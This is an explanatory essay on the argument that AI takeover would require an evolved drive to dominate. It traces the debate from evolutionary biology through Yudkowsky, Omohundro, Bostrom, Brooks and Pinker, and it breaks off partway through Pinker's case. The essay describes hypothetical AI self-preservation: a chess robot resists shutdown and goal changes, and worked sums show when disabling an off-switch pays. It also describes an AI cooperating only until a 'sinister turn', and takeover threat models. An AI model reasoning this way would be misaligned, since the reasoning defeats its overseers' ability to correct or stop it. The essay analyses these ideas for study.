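# The argument that AI takeover would need an evolved drive that machines do not acquire by accident

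## The argument and the biology behind it

The adaptation argument is a reason to doubt that an artificial intelligence (AI) would ever seize power on its own initiative. In such a takeover, one or more AI systems would take lasting control from humans against their will. Some psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers hold that seizing power is complicated, purposeful behaviour, that animals capable of it owe the capacity to a very long history of natural selection, and that machines have no such history. They conclude that an engineered system would lack the urge to dominate unless somebody put it there. The argument has no settled name in the literature, and "adaptation argument" is only a descriptive label.

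People who fear AI takeover tend to reason in three steps: very capable AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and systems with bad goals will be able to get control of the future. Grace (2022) set out these steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before looking for flaws in them. The adaptation argument bears on the first two. On this view, a system could be brilliant at chemistry or logistics without wanting control over anything.

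As numbered premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Takeover requires a motive to dominate and a long, coordinated course of action.
2. Both the motive and the course of action are complex and goal-directed.
3. Complexity of this kind comes only from selection or deliberate design.
4. No process has selected AI systems for it, and nobody will design it in.
5. So it is very unlikely to appear in an AI system by accident.

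Premise 1 combines a motive, wanting to dominate, with the competence to do it, and the two need different evidence. The competence includes gathering resources, carrying out a plan over weeks or years, adjusting when people resist, and hiding things when necessary. Developers have good reason to build most of it on purpose. Grace's first reason for expecting goal-directed systems is that goal-directed behaviour is worth money, and a system that can run a long project for a customer already has much of what a long hostile project would take. The claim that nobody will design it in is therefore hard to defend for competence, but much easier to defend for the motive. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun focus on the motive in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, granting that intelligence brings ability but denying that it brings a drive for domination.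 A drive, in this sense, is a standing motive that operates whether or not it serves any other goal.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. Goal-directed behaviour changes with circumstances so as to reach the same outcome, and it comes in degrees. Grace's scale runs from a thermostat, which has hardly any parts, through thermostats that also work the windows, to a system that would fund research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. She also imagines a machine that follows a huge list of fixed if-then responses. It might tidy a house reliably but never find a new way to do so when something blocked the old one. So goal-directedness alone does not imply complexity. Takeover would need something towards the far end of the scale, because people would get in the way and the system would have to find ways round them. Premise 2 therefore seems right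 about the competence takeover requires, but it is harder to say whether it is right about the motive. An animal's urge to dominate depends on a good deal of machinery for reading rank, remembering rivals and judging when to back down, but a machine that already had a detailed picture of the world might need only a small addition to aim at controlling it.

The phrase "by accident" in the conclusion has two senses. It can mean *by chance*, without any process that selects or optimises, as when a random string of letters happens to spell a word. It can also mean *unintended*, as when an optimising process produces something that the people running it did not want. For example, antibiotics used in a hospital select very efficiently for resistance, although the doctors don't want it.

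Premise 3 can be read in two ways, and the strength of the argument depends on which is meant. One reading is that complex goal-directed machinery never arises by chance. This is about as safe as any claim in biology, but the conclusion then rules out only an AI that acquires its ambitions by luck, which hardly anyone fears. The other reading is that such machinery never comes out of a process whose operators wanted something else. That would make the conclusion reassuring, but biology does not support the premise, because natural selection has no intentions and every eye and wing on Earth is therefore unintended. The Scientific American article describes a takeover as "accidental" in one paragraph and "inadvertent" in another, without distinguishing the two senses.

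### Why biologists credit selection with complex design

Natural selection needs inherited differences between members of a species. Variants that leave more offspring than others become more common, and small improvements accumulate over many generations. This process produces complex adaptations, which are traits with many interdependent parts that evolved because they helped ancestors reproduce.

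A trait's current usefulness is poor evidence of what it was selected for. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, the biologist George Williams wanted his colleagues to use the word "adaptation" sparingly. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, quote his condition, which is that one can trace the design to "a long period of selection for effectiveness in this particular role". Williams considered anything useful that failed this condition a fortuitous effect. Darwin had already applied much the same test to the gaps between the skull bones of young mammals. The gaps make birth easier and may even be indispensable to it, but young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have them too, so the gaps cannot have arisen to ease birth.

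The fullest statement of why selection explains complex traits comes from a dispute about language. Noam Chomsky and Stephen Jay Gould had suggested that the human language faculty might be a side effect of something else, such as a larger brain. In *Natural language and natural selection*, Pinker and Bloom (1990) argued that it could not be. Steven Pinker later became one of the best-known public defenders of the adaptation argument about AI. Pinker and Bloom start from what they call adaptive complexity, by which they mean a system of many interacting parts whose structure and arrangement suggest design for some function. Their example is the vertebrate eye, which has a transparent cover that bends light, a lens of variable focus, a light-sensitive layer where the image falls, a diaphragm that widens and narrows with the brightness, muscles that coordinate its movement with the other eye,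 and nerve circuits that detect edges, colour, motion and depth.

Only an extremely small fraction of the ways biology could arrange matter can focus an image, so a process unaffected by how well an animal sees will almost never produce an eye. Pinker and Bloom argue that genetic drift, the random wandering of gene frequencies, would need a near-miracle to do so, and that a general law of growth that produced a working eye as a side effect of, say, a bigger head would be just as absurd. Under selection, however, "the criterion of being good at seeing can play a causal role". Animals that see slightly better leave slightly more offspring, so how well eyes work affects which eyes exist in the next generation.

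The steps also have to be small. A single large random change to an eyeless animal would almost certainly produce something useless rather than a whole eye, but a lineage can pass through a series of forms, each a little better than the last. To explain what use 5 percent of an eye could be, Pinker and Bloom borrow Richard Dawkins's answer that vision 5 percent as good as ours is well worth having for an animal that would otherwise have none, and that 6 percent is better still.

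Saying that something is designed for a function risks circularity. If observers can choose any function they like, a lump of clay is perfectly designed to fill exactly the space it fills. Pinker and Bloom reply that biologists posit far fewer functions than there are organs and must be able to connect each function to survival and reproduction. They add that independent checks exist, as when unrelated lineages converge on the same structure or engineers build a camera that turns out to resemble an eye. This reply seems adequate for eyes but helps less with a trained AI system, where "survival and reproduction" has no agreed counterpart.

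Pinker and Bloom credit selection for a trait only if it shows complex design and no alternative process could produce it. They had checked the alternatives available to organisms. Anyone who uses this standard to support premise 3 has to check again for machines, which may come out of processes that no organism ever went through. Pinker and Bloom also start from a complex trait and infer that selection produced it. Defenders of the adaptation argument instead infer that machines lack the trait because they lack a particular history of selection, which follows only if the word "only" in premise 3 is strictly true.

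John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, took the same approach to the mind as a whole. In *Toward an adaptationist psycholinguistics* (1990), they complained that cognitive psychology had too little adaptationist thinking, whereas Gould had complained of too much in biology. Their programme treats emotions and motives as complex adaptations, just as eyes are. This view connects the reasoning about anatomy to the claim that a desire for dominance must have an evolutionary history.

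### The ten-gene calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) uses a short calculation to show how interdependent parts behave under selection. It appears near the start of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter he drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He is among the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, so he was not offering the calculation in support of the adaptation argument.

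Suppose an adaptation has ten necessary parts, each depending on one gene, and suppose that half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. The chance that an individual has all ten is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}.$$

Only about one individual in a thousand has the working adaptation. The other 1,023 carry assorted pieces of it that do nothing.

If an adaptation needs ten independent genes and half the population carries each one, a carrier of any one gene has a 1 in 512 chance of having the other nine. If the complete set raised an individual's number of offspring by 10 percent and an incomplete set did nothing, the average carrier would gain only about 0.02 percent, so selection would barely favour the gene. Sexual reproduction would also usually break up a complete set within one generation. If someone with all ten genes mates at random, and the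 child inherits each gene from either parent with equal odds, the child has a three in four chance of having any given gene but only about a 1 in 18 chance of having all ten. But if everybody already has the other nine genes, each carrier of the tenth gets the whole 10 percent. Complex machinery therefore has to accumulate in order, with each part becoming nearly universal before selection can favour another part that relies on it.

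Yudkowsky, crediting work by Tooby and Cosmides, concludes that complex, interdependent machinery must be common to a whole sexually reproducing species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. He uses this point to warn against anthropomorphism. Humans share so much mental machinery that they forget it is there, and then expect to find it in minds that do not have it.

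A chance of 1 in 1,024 doesn't show that it is very hard for parts to come together by luck. In a species of a million, about 977 individuals would have the full set. The calculation also assumes ten working genes that already fit one another, each present in half the population, and doesn't explain where they came from. Pinker and Bloom's point about the eye involves much longer odds, though they gave no number.

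Multiplying the chances together is also valid only when the parts arise independently. Tossing ten coins until all of them show heads at once takes an average of 1,024 tosses of the whole set. Leaving the heads on the table each time and tossing only the tails again takes an average of a little under five rounds. The multiplication therefore doesn't apply to a process that keeps partial successes, provided that a partial success is useful, which it is not in Yudkowsky's example. Whether the calculation is relevant to how training shapes an AI system is a separate dispute.

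### By-products and exaptations

Biologists also recognise useful traits that selection did not build for their present use. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, argued for taking such traits seriously, using an example from architecture. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces left between rounded arches that support a dome. The basilica of San Marco in Venice has spandrels because its builders wanted a dome, but each one holds a mosaic that fits so well that a visitor might think the space was made for it. Similarly, a by-product in biology is a trait that selection did not favour but that comes with something selection did favour. Examples include the redness of blood and the hollow at the back of the knee.

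Gould and Vrba coined the term "exaptation" for by-products and older adaptations that later take on a new use. Their main illustration is feathers, and it relies on a common hypothesis about birds that they do not insist on. On this hypothesis, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and flight later made use of both. The black heron of Africa has since added another use, spreading its wings over shallow water as a canopy so that it can see the fish. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015) objects that a penguin's flipper is just an older structure modified by selection, which needs no new word. Both sides accept that old parts take on new functions and disagree only about the term.

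Pinker and Bloom argue that a by-product is limited in what it can do without further selection. They use the example of a mosaic of an evangelist in the triangular space created by an arch. The arch produces the space, but the mosaic needs a designer, a role that selection plays in biology. They allow that an unmodified structure can take on a new job if the new job is easier than the old one. A wing can serve as a sunshade without modification because a great many arrangements of matter can block a reflection, while very few can fly. When an insect's solar heating panel becomes a working wing, the new job is harder, so selection must have shaped the wing.

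It's not obvious which of these examples an AI takeover would resemble. A system already very good at planning and persuasion might need no new machinery to use those skills against its operators, which would make the heron the right comparison. But outwitting people who are on their guard might be so much harder than anything the system had learned to do that the heating panel is the better comparison. The answer depends on what the system can already do, so biology does not settle it.

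Reading and mathematics are hard to reconcile with a strict version of premise 3. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people could not read, so selection has had neither the time nor the opportunity to build an organ for reading. Pinker and Bloom themselves class writing and the alphabet as human inventions, unlike language. Yet reading is complex. The eyes jump along the line, and the brain recognises letters in different typefaces and uses them to work out grammar and meaning within a fraction of a second. Mathematics is even further removed from anything that helped our ancestors reproduce. Gould and Vrba explain how such abilities can arise by citing Darwin's disagreement with Alfred Russel Wallace, who thought that selection could not have built the human brain because people had mental powers they had no use for. Darwin recognised that a brain built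 by selection for one set of complicated tasks can do many other things because it is so intricate.

Defenders of premise 3 can fairly answer that nobody learns to read by accident, since people designed scripts to suit human eyes and teachers spend years drilling children in them. This saves the premise, but it adds learning within a single lifetime to the list of things that can produce complex behaviour, and AI systems learn too. The examples are also abilities, and no one is born with a drive to do algebra, so they weaken the competence half of the argument more than the motive half. People do come to want things that no ancestor could have wanted, such as a balanced stamp collection, but a defender can say that these wants come from older motives like status, and that would be hard to disprove.

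### Training a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network is a very large formula that turns an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them, and at the outset their values are random and the guesses worthless. Training consists of showing the network an example, measuring how wrong its output is, and working out by calculus, for every parameter, which way a slight change would reduce the error. The computer then nudges all the parameters at once in those directions and goes on to the next examples. This is gradient descent, and in symbols each step is

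$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for its slope in each parameter and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

A network with one parameter can illustrate gradient descent. Let the output be $w$ times the input, let the input be 2 and the right answer 6, and start with $w = 1$. The output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with a step size of 0.05 the parameter rises by 0.8, to 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. Another step takes $w$ to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ arbitrarily close to 3, although the programmer never enters that value.

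In reinforcement learning, the system acts, something scores the outcome (the rules of a game, an automatic test of a computer program, a person's rating), and the training procedure makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. Nobody has to show the system the right answer, and developers may not know beforehand which behaviour will score well. Developers of chatbots commonly first train the network to predict enormous amounts of text and then apply reinforcement learning to its answers.

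Every adjustment in training depends on the error or the score, so training is not chance. It also differs from the way an engineer designs a bridge. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the data and the scoring method, but the procedure finds the parameters, and no one designs the mechanism inside the network that produces the good answers. Pinker and Bloom's phrase about seeing fits training surprisingly well, because the criterion of being good at the task plays a causal role in what the network becomes. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent works on one network rather than a population, calculates the direction of improvement rather than relying on mutations, and does not reshuffle genes.

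Premise 3 allows for selection or deliberate design, and training fits neither well. The natural repair is to count training as a kind of selection. The argument then depends on premise 4, which becomes a claim about what training selects for, directly or as a by-product. Grace's essay lists doubts about AI risk, but it also acknowledges a reason for concern, which is that training may produce goal-directed systems nobody intended. She did not know what sort of entity training most naturally produces, and guessed in 2022 that it was closer to the machine of fixed responses. Defenders of the adaptation argument can reply that training selects by a different criterion than evolution did. Animals that failed to survive and compete left no descendants, whereas a network can reach a low error on its examples without outlasting or outranking anything.

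## 2001 to 2012: rebellion as an evolved trait, and power as a useful means

Yudkowsky applied the biology of complex adaptations to machines five years before he drafted the chapter with the ten-gene calculation. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to work out how to design an AI that makes plans in the real world and reliably helps people rather than harming them. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, released the book-length text in June 2001. Its fourth chapter contains an early and unusually explicit version of the adaptation argument.

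Yudkowsky had in mind a program able to rewrite its own code, not a trained neural network. His "supergoals" are final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and his "subgoals" are instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else.

### The punched AI

A human who is punched in the nose feels a surge of adrenaline and makes fists before thinking. A young AI has no such reflex, so on Yudkowsky's account it would only notice that something bad and unexpected had happened. If it started from nothing, it would have to work out a surprising amount before it hit back.

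The AI would have to see that the punch might recur and is worth preventing. If it understood that the person was aiming, it would see that standing somewhere else next time wouldn't help. With a better model of the attacker, it could trace the punch to a decision and the decision to a motive, then try to block the fist, change the decision or remove the motive. Hitting the attacker isn't an obvious way to do any of this, and seems only to add an injured human to the situation. Yudkowsky compares hitting back to changing your shirt when the fire alarm goes off. He thinks a young AI would be more likely to ask whether it should occasionally punch itself in the nose.

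The AI would also need the idea of hostility. Yudkowsky imagines a technophobe pulling a gigabyte of memory out of an AI that runs a city's traffic. The AI could easily tell that it now had too little memory to model congestion. But to recognise an attack on itself, it would have to know that people hate particular individuals, and that this person wasn't simply opposed to memory chips or punctual commuters. It might get the idea of an opponent, whose gains are its own losses, from experience of chess, but it would have to discover this idea, which people have from birth.

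Even then the AI would lack a reason to strike. It might know about Tit for Tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. Tit for Tat would suggest hitting back, but it wouldn't show that doing so would help the AI. Retaliation helps if it changes what people do later, so the AI would have to know that human attackers take the prospect of retaliation into account. It would also have to consider the onlookers, who in Yudkowsky's example start shouting for the machine's destruction as soon as it hits a human.

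Humans inherit an urge to retaliate, along with other instincts that limit how severely they do it. Yudkowsky regards this urge as a complex adaptation, and such adaptations "don't just materialize spontaneously in source code". In his view, a young AI might choose to retaliate but would not feel the need to.

The long list of discoveries is vivid, but it depends on the AI starting with a blank slate, and Yudkowsky doubted that a real one would. He expected it to have read large archives of the internet, which would contain thousands or perhaps millions of hints that humans punch back. The AI's ignorance would therefore protect people only briefly, and the more durable part of his case is the difference between instinct and reasoning.

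### Retaliation by instinct and by reasoning

An instinct to retaliate operates even when retaliation does no good. An AI that decides to retaliate by reasoning does so only when it expects retaliation to serve some other goal, and it stops when it no longer expects that. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why humans evolved the instinct. Retaliation is much older than general intelligence. Genes cannot store an abstract belief such as "hitting back makes future punches less likely". Even if they could, neurons work at only about 200 steps a second, compared with two billion for a computer processor in 2001, so there is little time for deduction in a fight.

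People repeatedly told Yudkowsky that a clever AI would see the value of retaliation and then install the instinct in itself, because an instinct is quicker. He estimated the gain in speed at between 0.01 and 1 percent. But the instinct would sometimes make the AI retaliate when doing so harmed its final goals, and it would use those goals to decide whether to install the instinct. He concluded that the AI would almost certainly keep retaliation as an instrumental goal rather than as an instinct. His reasoning holds as long as speed is the only benefit of an instinct.

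### Selfishness as an addition

Yudkowsky makes the same case about selfishness, by which he means any set of goals centred on the agent itself. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so every human instinct evolved around the individual who has it. He suggests that a young AI asked about its own welfare would reply, "The welfare of what?", because an AI's goals would not centre on itself unless someone made them do so.

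Yudkowsky argues that the ability to represent itself does not make a mind favour itself. If self-representation were the cause, a goal system would come to value the goal system, but humans value the whole person, which is what reproduces. He also points out that he relied on his computer for many of his aims without valuing it for its own sake, and that an AI could regard its own parts in the same way. He concludes that selfishness is "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". This mattered to him as a designer because he thought it hopeless to suppress selfishness in a mind that could rewrite itself, and suppression would be unnecessary if the mind had never been selfish.

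Yudkowsky treats the pursuit of power as another product of human evolution. In small tribes, politics helped decide who ate and who found the best mates, so people evolved to resent low status and to replace the chief when they got the chance. Selection even favoured self-deception, because among equally able candidates for chief, the one who wrongly believed he would do far better than the others could make the grandest promises without lying. An AI has no such ancestors, and Yudkowsky calls the idea that it would rebel out of hidden, burning resentment "outright silly".

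He also considered the possibility that programmers might breed AIs by artificial evolution. He replied that they would have to reproduce the exotic conditions that favoured a human trait to get it this way, and that those conditions wouldn't arise by accident. Selecting programs by their test scores would more probably produce an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem it was given. This prediction is only partly reassuring, because it rules out an AI with a chieftain's desire for power but not one that cares only about its score.

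### What Yudkowsky conceded

Yudkowsky thought a machine without human instincts could still be dangerous. He wrote that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, and guaranteed only that it would not make speeches about how humans' time was over. In his view, Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things.

A footnote about the traffic controller describes a serious harm, though not a takeover, that involves no evolved motive. A well-designed AI would reduce congestion because people want to arrive on time, and would drop that aim when it conflicted with their other interests. An AI that regarded congestion as bad in itself might begin running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It would do this without ill will or fanaticism about traffic, because it had never considered that running people over was bad.

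In another footnote, Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly stupid AI might retrieve the response "punch back" from its memories of human literature. The AI would have little sense of context, so it might equally well try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. Yudkowsky mentions this as a curiosity, but it matters more now that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing.

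Yudkowsky's most important concession is that an AI of roughly human power would have reason to get along with people who could hurt it or who had something it wanted. He says this holds for practically any final goal, including building a 200-foot cheesecake and exterminating humanity. He calls such cooperation "a convergent subgoal", and expects the motive to last only until AIs have the physical means to attempt to wipe people out. So by 2001 he had described how very different final goals can lead to the same instrumental one, but his example was peaceful behaviour. He also knew the story of an AI that is asked to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and turns the Solar System into computer hardware, killing everyone in the process. He answered that builders might manage to give the AI the same understanding that lets people see what is wrong with this.

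### From reassurance to warning

By 2006 Yudkowsky was drawing a darker conclusion from the same biology. In an article for a Terasem journal, Yudkowsky (2006) still maintained that human emotions "are only built into us by natural selection". The same year's draft chapter with the ten-gene calculation has a new version of the argument about installing instincts. An illustrator who has drawn a giant insect carrying off a woman might defend the picture by saying that advanced insects would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. Yudkowsky replies that an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

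By 2006 he took less comfort from this. In 2001 the absence of selfishness was the "foundation stone" of his plan for a friendly machine. In the 2006 chapter, he concluded from the absence of human motives mainly that people cannot predict an AI by imagining themselves in its place, since two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. This undermines hopeful predictions as much as frightening ones. He then described a route to catastrophe in which researchers accumulate algorithms that work, much as natural selection accumulated useful mutations, and feel sure that the combined system will be friendly even though they don't understand it. He thought their ignorance alone would be survivable if they recognised it, and that the danger lay in their mistaken confidence.

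The shift was not a complete reversal, because *Creating Friendly AI* had already said that failure could cost humanity its future. But Yudkowsky kept the premise about complex adaptations and gave up most of the reassurance he had drawn from it. This was consistent, because the premise implies that an AI would no more acquire human decency by accident than human ambition.

### Omohundro's chess robot

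In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro turned the point about instrumental goals into a general prediction. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The word "drives" is unfortunate here, because Omohundro's drives are means to some other goal rather than standing motives.

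In a short talk on the paper, whose transcript was published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) considered a robot with a goal that sounds harmless, which is only to play chess well. He assumed that the robot takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve this, and that it makes no difference whether engineers built it from neural networks or something else. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason to care about the people who own the computers. No one has to program in self-protection or greed. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

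The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later piece by Omohundro, gives the example of somebody trying to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist, because playing checkers would leave it less time for chess.

Omohundro added that self-improving systems would write their goals down as a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He argued that inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep travelling in a circle forever. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove them in advance. This step seems weaker than the others, but they don't depend on it, because an AI with slightly inconsistent preferences can still notice that it won't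 play any chess if it is switched off.

Carl Shulman pointed out an exception to goal preservation, which Omohundro included in his talk. The exception is also a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that retaliation would remain instrumental. Suppose an AI loses 5 units of whatever it values when a stranger punches it, and would lose another 2 by hitting back. If they will never meet again and nobody is watching, hitting back achieves nothing, so an AI that calculates will not do it. A stranger who knows this can punch with impunity. But suppose the AI has rewritten its goals to include a taste for revenge worth 3 units, and has let everyone inspect the change. Hitting back now leaves it 1 unit better off than not hitting back. The stranger can foresee this and stays away, so the AI has avoided the loss of 5 by giving itself something very like an instinct.

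The exception applies only if other parties can verify an AI's goals, but the adaptation argument does not account for it. Under premise 3, complex motives can come from deliberate design, and under premise 4, no one will design this one. Both Yudkowsky's critics and Shulman had noticed that the AI itself could be the designer.

Many people disliked Omohundro's conclusion. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members standing up red in the face and screaming, although his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic and could explain it to his friends. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post from Utrecht University, makes a calmer objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions the program searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which represent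 the board but don't represent their power supply. But Omohundro's robot has to represent the wider world, including itself, and choose among actions in it.

Omohundro had cited people's appetite for self-improvement as support, but *AI prediction case study 5* objects that plenty of people have no such appetite and many reject high-powered careers. His argument therefore requires either that AIs would differ from these people, or that the people too would develop the drives if they became superintelligent. The paper finds this plausible but notes that Omohundro offers no real evidence for it. His supporters can reply that humans have many final goals, such as leisure and company, which compete with the pursuit of power. That explains the human cases, but it also weakens the prediction for an AI with a similar mixture of goals.

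### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reply its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He accepted nearly everything Yudkowsky had said about human motives. An intelligent alien, as a product of evolution, might well care about food, injury, its offspring or its reputation, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and Bostrom thought such a goal would be easier to build than human-like values.

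He generalised this as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind too simple to hold a complicated goal, or one that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not remain intelligent. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals engineers will actually produce. It partly supports defenders of the adaptation argument, because it implies that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate. But such a machine need not be kind either, so no one can count on it to recognise for itself that people matter.

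Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent also has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because it is more likely to work for that goal later if it still has it. For software, keeping the goal may matter even more than survival, because a program can copy itself or move to another machine, and the original doesn't need to survive as long as something continues to pursue the same goal.

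Resources are a harder case, since people often accumulate wealth for status, and a machine without rivals would have no reason to seek status. Bostrom answers that matter and energy are useful for almost any goal, because they can provide backups, defences and faster thinking. He applies this to an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them and build better instruments to check the count, since each test makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. This assumes that the agent will pursue even a tiny gain in certainty whenever the gain outweighs what it gives up, and that it gives up almost nothing to get more resources. An agent satisfied with 99.9 percent certainty would stop. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to expand easily or that face equally powerful competitors.

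He objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people in modern societies file tax returns, whatever kind of life they want, because failing to file causes trouble. Nobody would say that humans have a drive to file taxes, and the behavior is not an evolved adaptation.

### The premise under attack, and what the reply assumes

The tax return example shows that instrumental convergence challenges premise 2 of the adaptation argument, which treats the motive for takeover as something complex that needs a special history to explain it. On Omohundro's and Bostrom's account, a planner can arrive at that motive by reasoning from whatever other goals it has. The planning ability this requires is complex, but it is general, and developers have commercial reasons to build it. Premise 3 can then be entirely true of instincts without ruling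 out a takeover.

How far the conclusion follows depends on the details, as some invented numbers for the chess robot can show. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its owner will switch it off tonight for good, and that otherwise it will play another 10,000 games. If it does nothing, it can expect

$$0.8 \times 10{,}000 = 8{,}000$$

games. If disabling the switch takes up the time of 50 games and removes the risk entirely, it can expect 9,950. The same sum would come out the same way for paperclips or digits of pi, so the final goal hardly matters.

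Now suppose that the robot wants only to win the game already on the board, and will finish it before the owner gets home. Interfering with the switch gains it nothing. Or suppose that it still wants to play for years but has a 30 percent chance of being caught at the switch and dismantled. Its expectation falls to

$$0.7 \times 9{,}950 = 6{,}965$$

games, and it does better to leave the switch alone. The reply therefore assumes a goal that lasts, and a planner capable enough to expect that it will succeed. Yudkowsky's remark about friendship has the same structure, since it pays an AI to get along with people while they are still its rough equals. Bostrom gives the point its most unsettling form. An AI that wants digits of pi might cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more digits, and its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more from destroying humanity.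 On this account, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one.

A motive to stay switched on also falls far short of a motive to rule. It leads to one only if humans are a real obstacle, control is an easier way around them than persuasion or trade, and none of the AI's other goals count against taking control. Bostrom argues that some of these conditions hold for a superintelligence without serious rivals, since he thinks people would be possible threats to it and are in any case made of matter it could use. The argument is much less clear for an AI that has to live among other AIs and well-armed governments. In later public debate, the example changed from a chess robot to one that fetches coffee, and other researchers tried to turn the verbal reasoning into theorems.

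Omohundro and Bostrom say little about how an AI would come to have a lasting goal. Omohundro builds one into his definition of an intelligent system. Bostrom mentions that designers might succeed in installing one, or that an AI made by copying a human brain might inherit its motives, but instrumental convergence starts from an agent that already has a goal. A defender of the adaptation argument can therefore accept the whole derivation and still deny that engineers will produce such an agent unless they set out to. Premise 4 must then rule out unintended lasting goals of almost any kind, whereas in 2001 it had to rule out only an unintended urge to dominate.

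## 2014 to 2023: the public case made by Pinker, Zador and LeCun

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the fear of AI takeover to a wide audience. Over the next few years, several well-known scientists responded in magazines and on websites. They focused on the idea of a machine that craves power. The reply that a machine might seek power as an instrumental goal, a means to some other end, did not get a full public debate until September 2019. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, then debated it with LeCun and Zador on Facebook.

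### Brooks on intent and advance warning

Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, told worried readers to relax in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had enabled machines to recognise pictures of cats, but he thought it did not give them intentions, overarching goals or wants. He argued that a malevolent AI would need an intent, enough understanding of people to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than human ones. He thought the next 30 years might, with spectacular luck, bring AI with the intentionality of a lizard, and that a malevolent AI would most likely take centuries.

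He considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot then in existence. It comes out on schedule and finds its way around moved furniture. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. This behaviour is goal-directed and somewhat more sophisticated than that of Grace's thermostat. But the Roomba treats a person like any other obstacle, and nothing in its software represents houses or the people who live in them and make the dirt.

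Brooks's case rests on what engineers knew how to build in 2014, not on evolution, so it supports premise 4 only while it remains true. The part about understanding soon became outdated, and by 2023 the case rested mostly on intent. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the Canadian outlet The Hub (2023) that the language model GPT-4 could translate English into Chinese and turn a lullaby into a sonnet.

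Brooks made a separate argument about timing in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, adapted from his September 2017 blog essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. Long before anyone builds an evil superintelligence, he wrote, there will be less intelligent and less belligerent machines. Before those there will be grumpy ones, before those annoying ones, and before those arrogant and unpleasant ones. He argued that people will adjust both the machines and the world around them along the way. He accepted that there might be challenges but didn't expect them to be sudden.

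Brooks's argument is partly a joke, but it fits badly with the adaptation argument. Nobody would build a grumpy machine on purpose, so Brooks is predicting that engineers will produce bad dispositions by accident, then notice and correct them. Whether they would notice depends on whether the bad disposition appears before the skill to hide it. Clumsy early systems would probably reveal their bad dispositions. But Bostrom worried about a system that behaves well because it is still weak, and such a system might never go through a grumpy stage.

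### Pinker on being smart and wanting something

Pinker (2015) gave the argument its evolutionary form in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, his answer to a question about thinking machines that the website Edge had put to a large group of thinkers. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal itself comes from somewhere else, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker attributed despots and serial killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He thought that people who expect robots to depose their masters were projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto intelligence in general. He found it telling that so few of them imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

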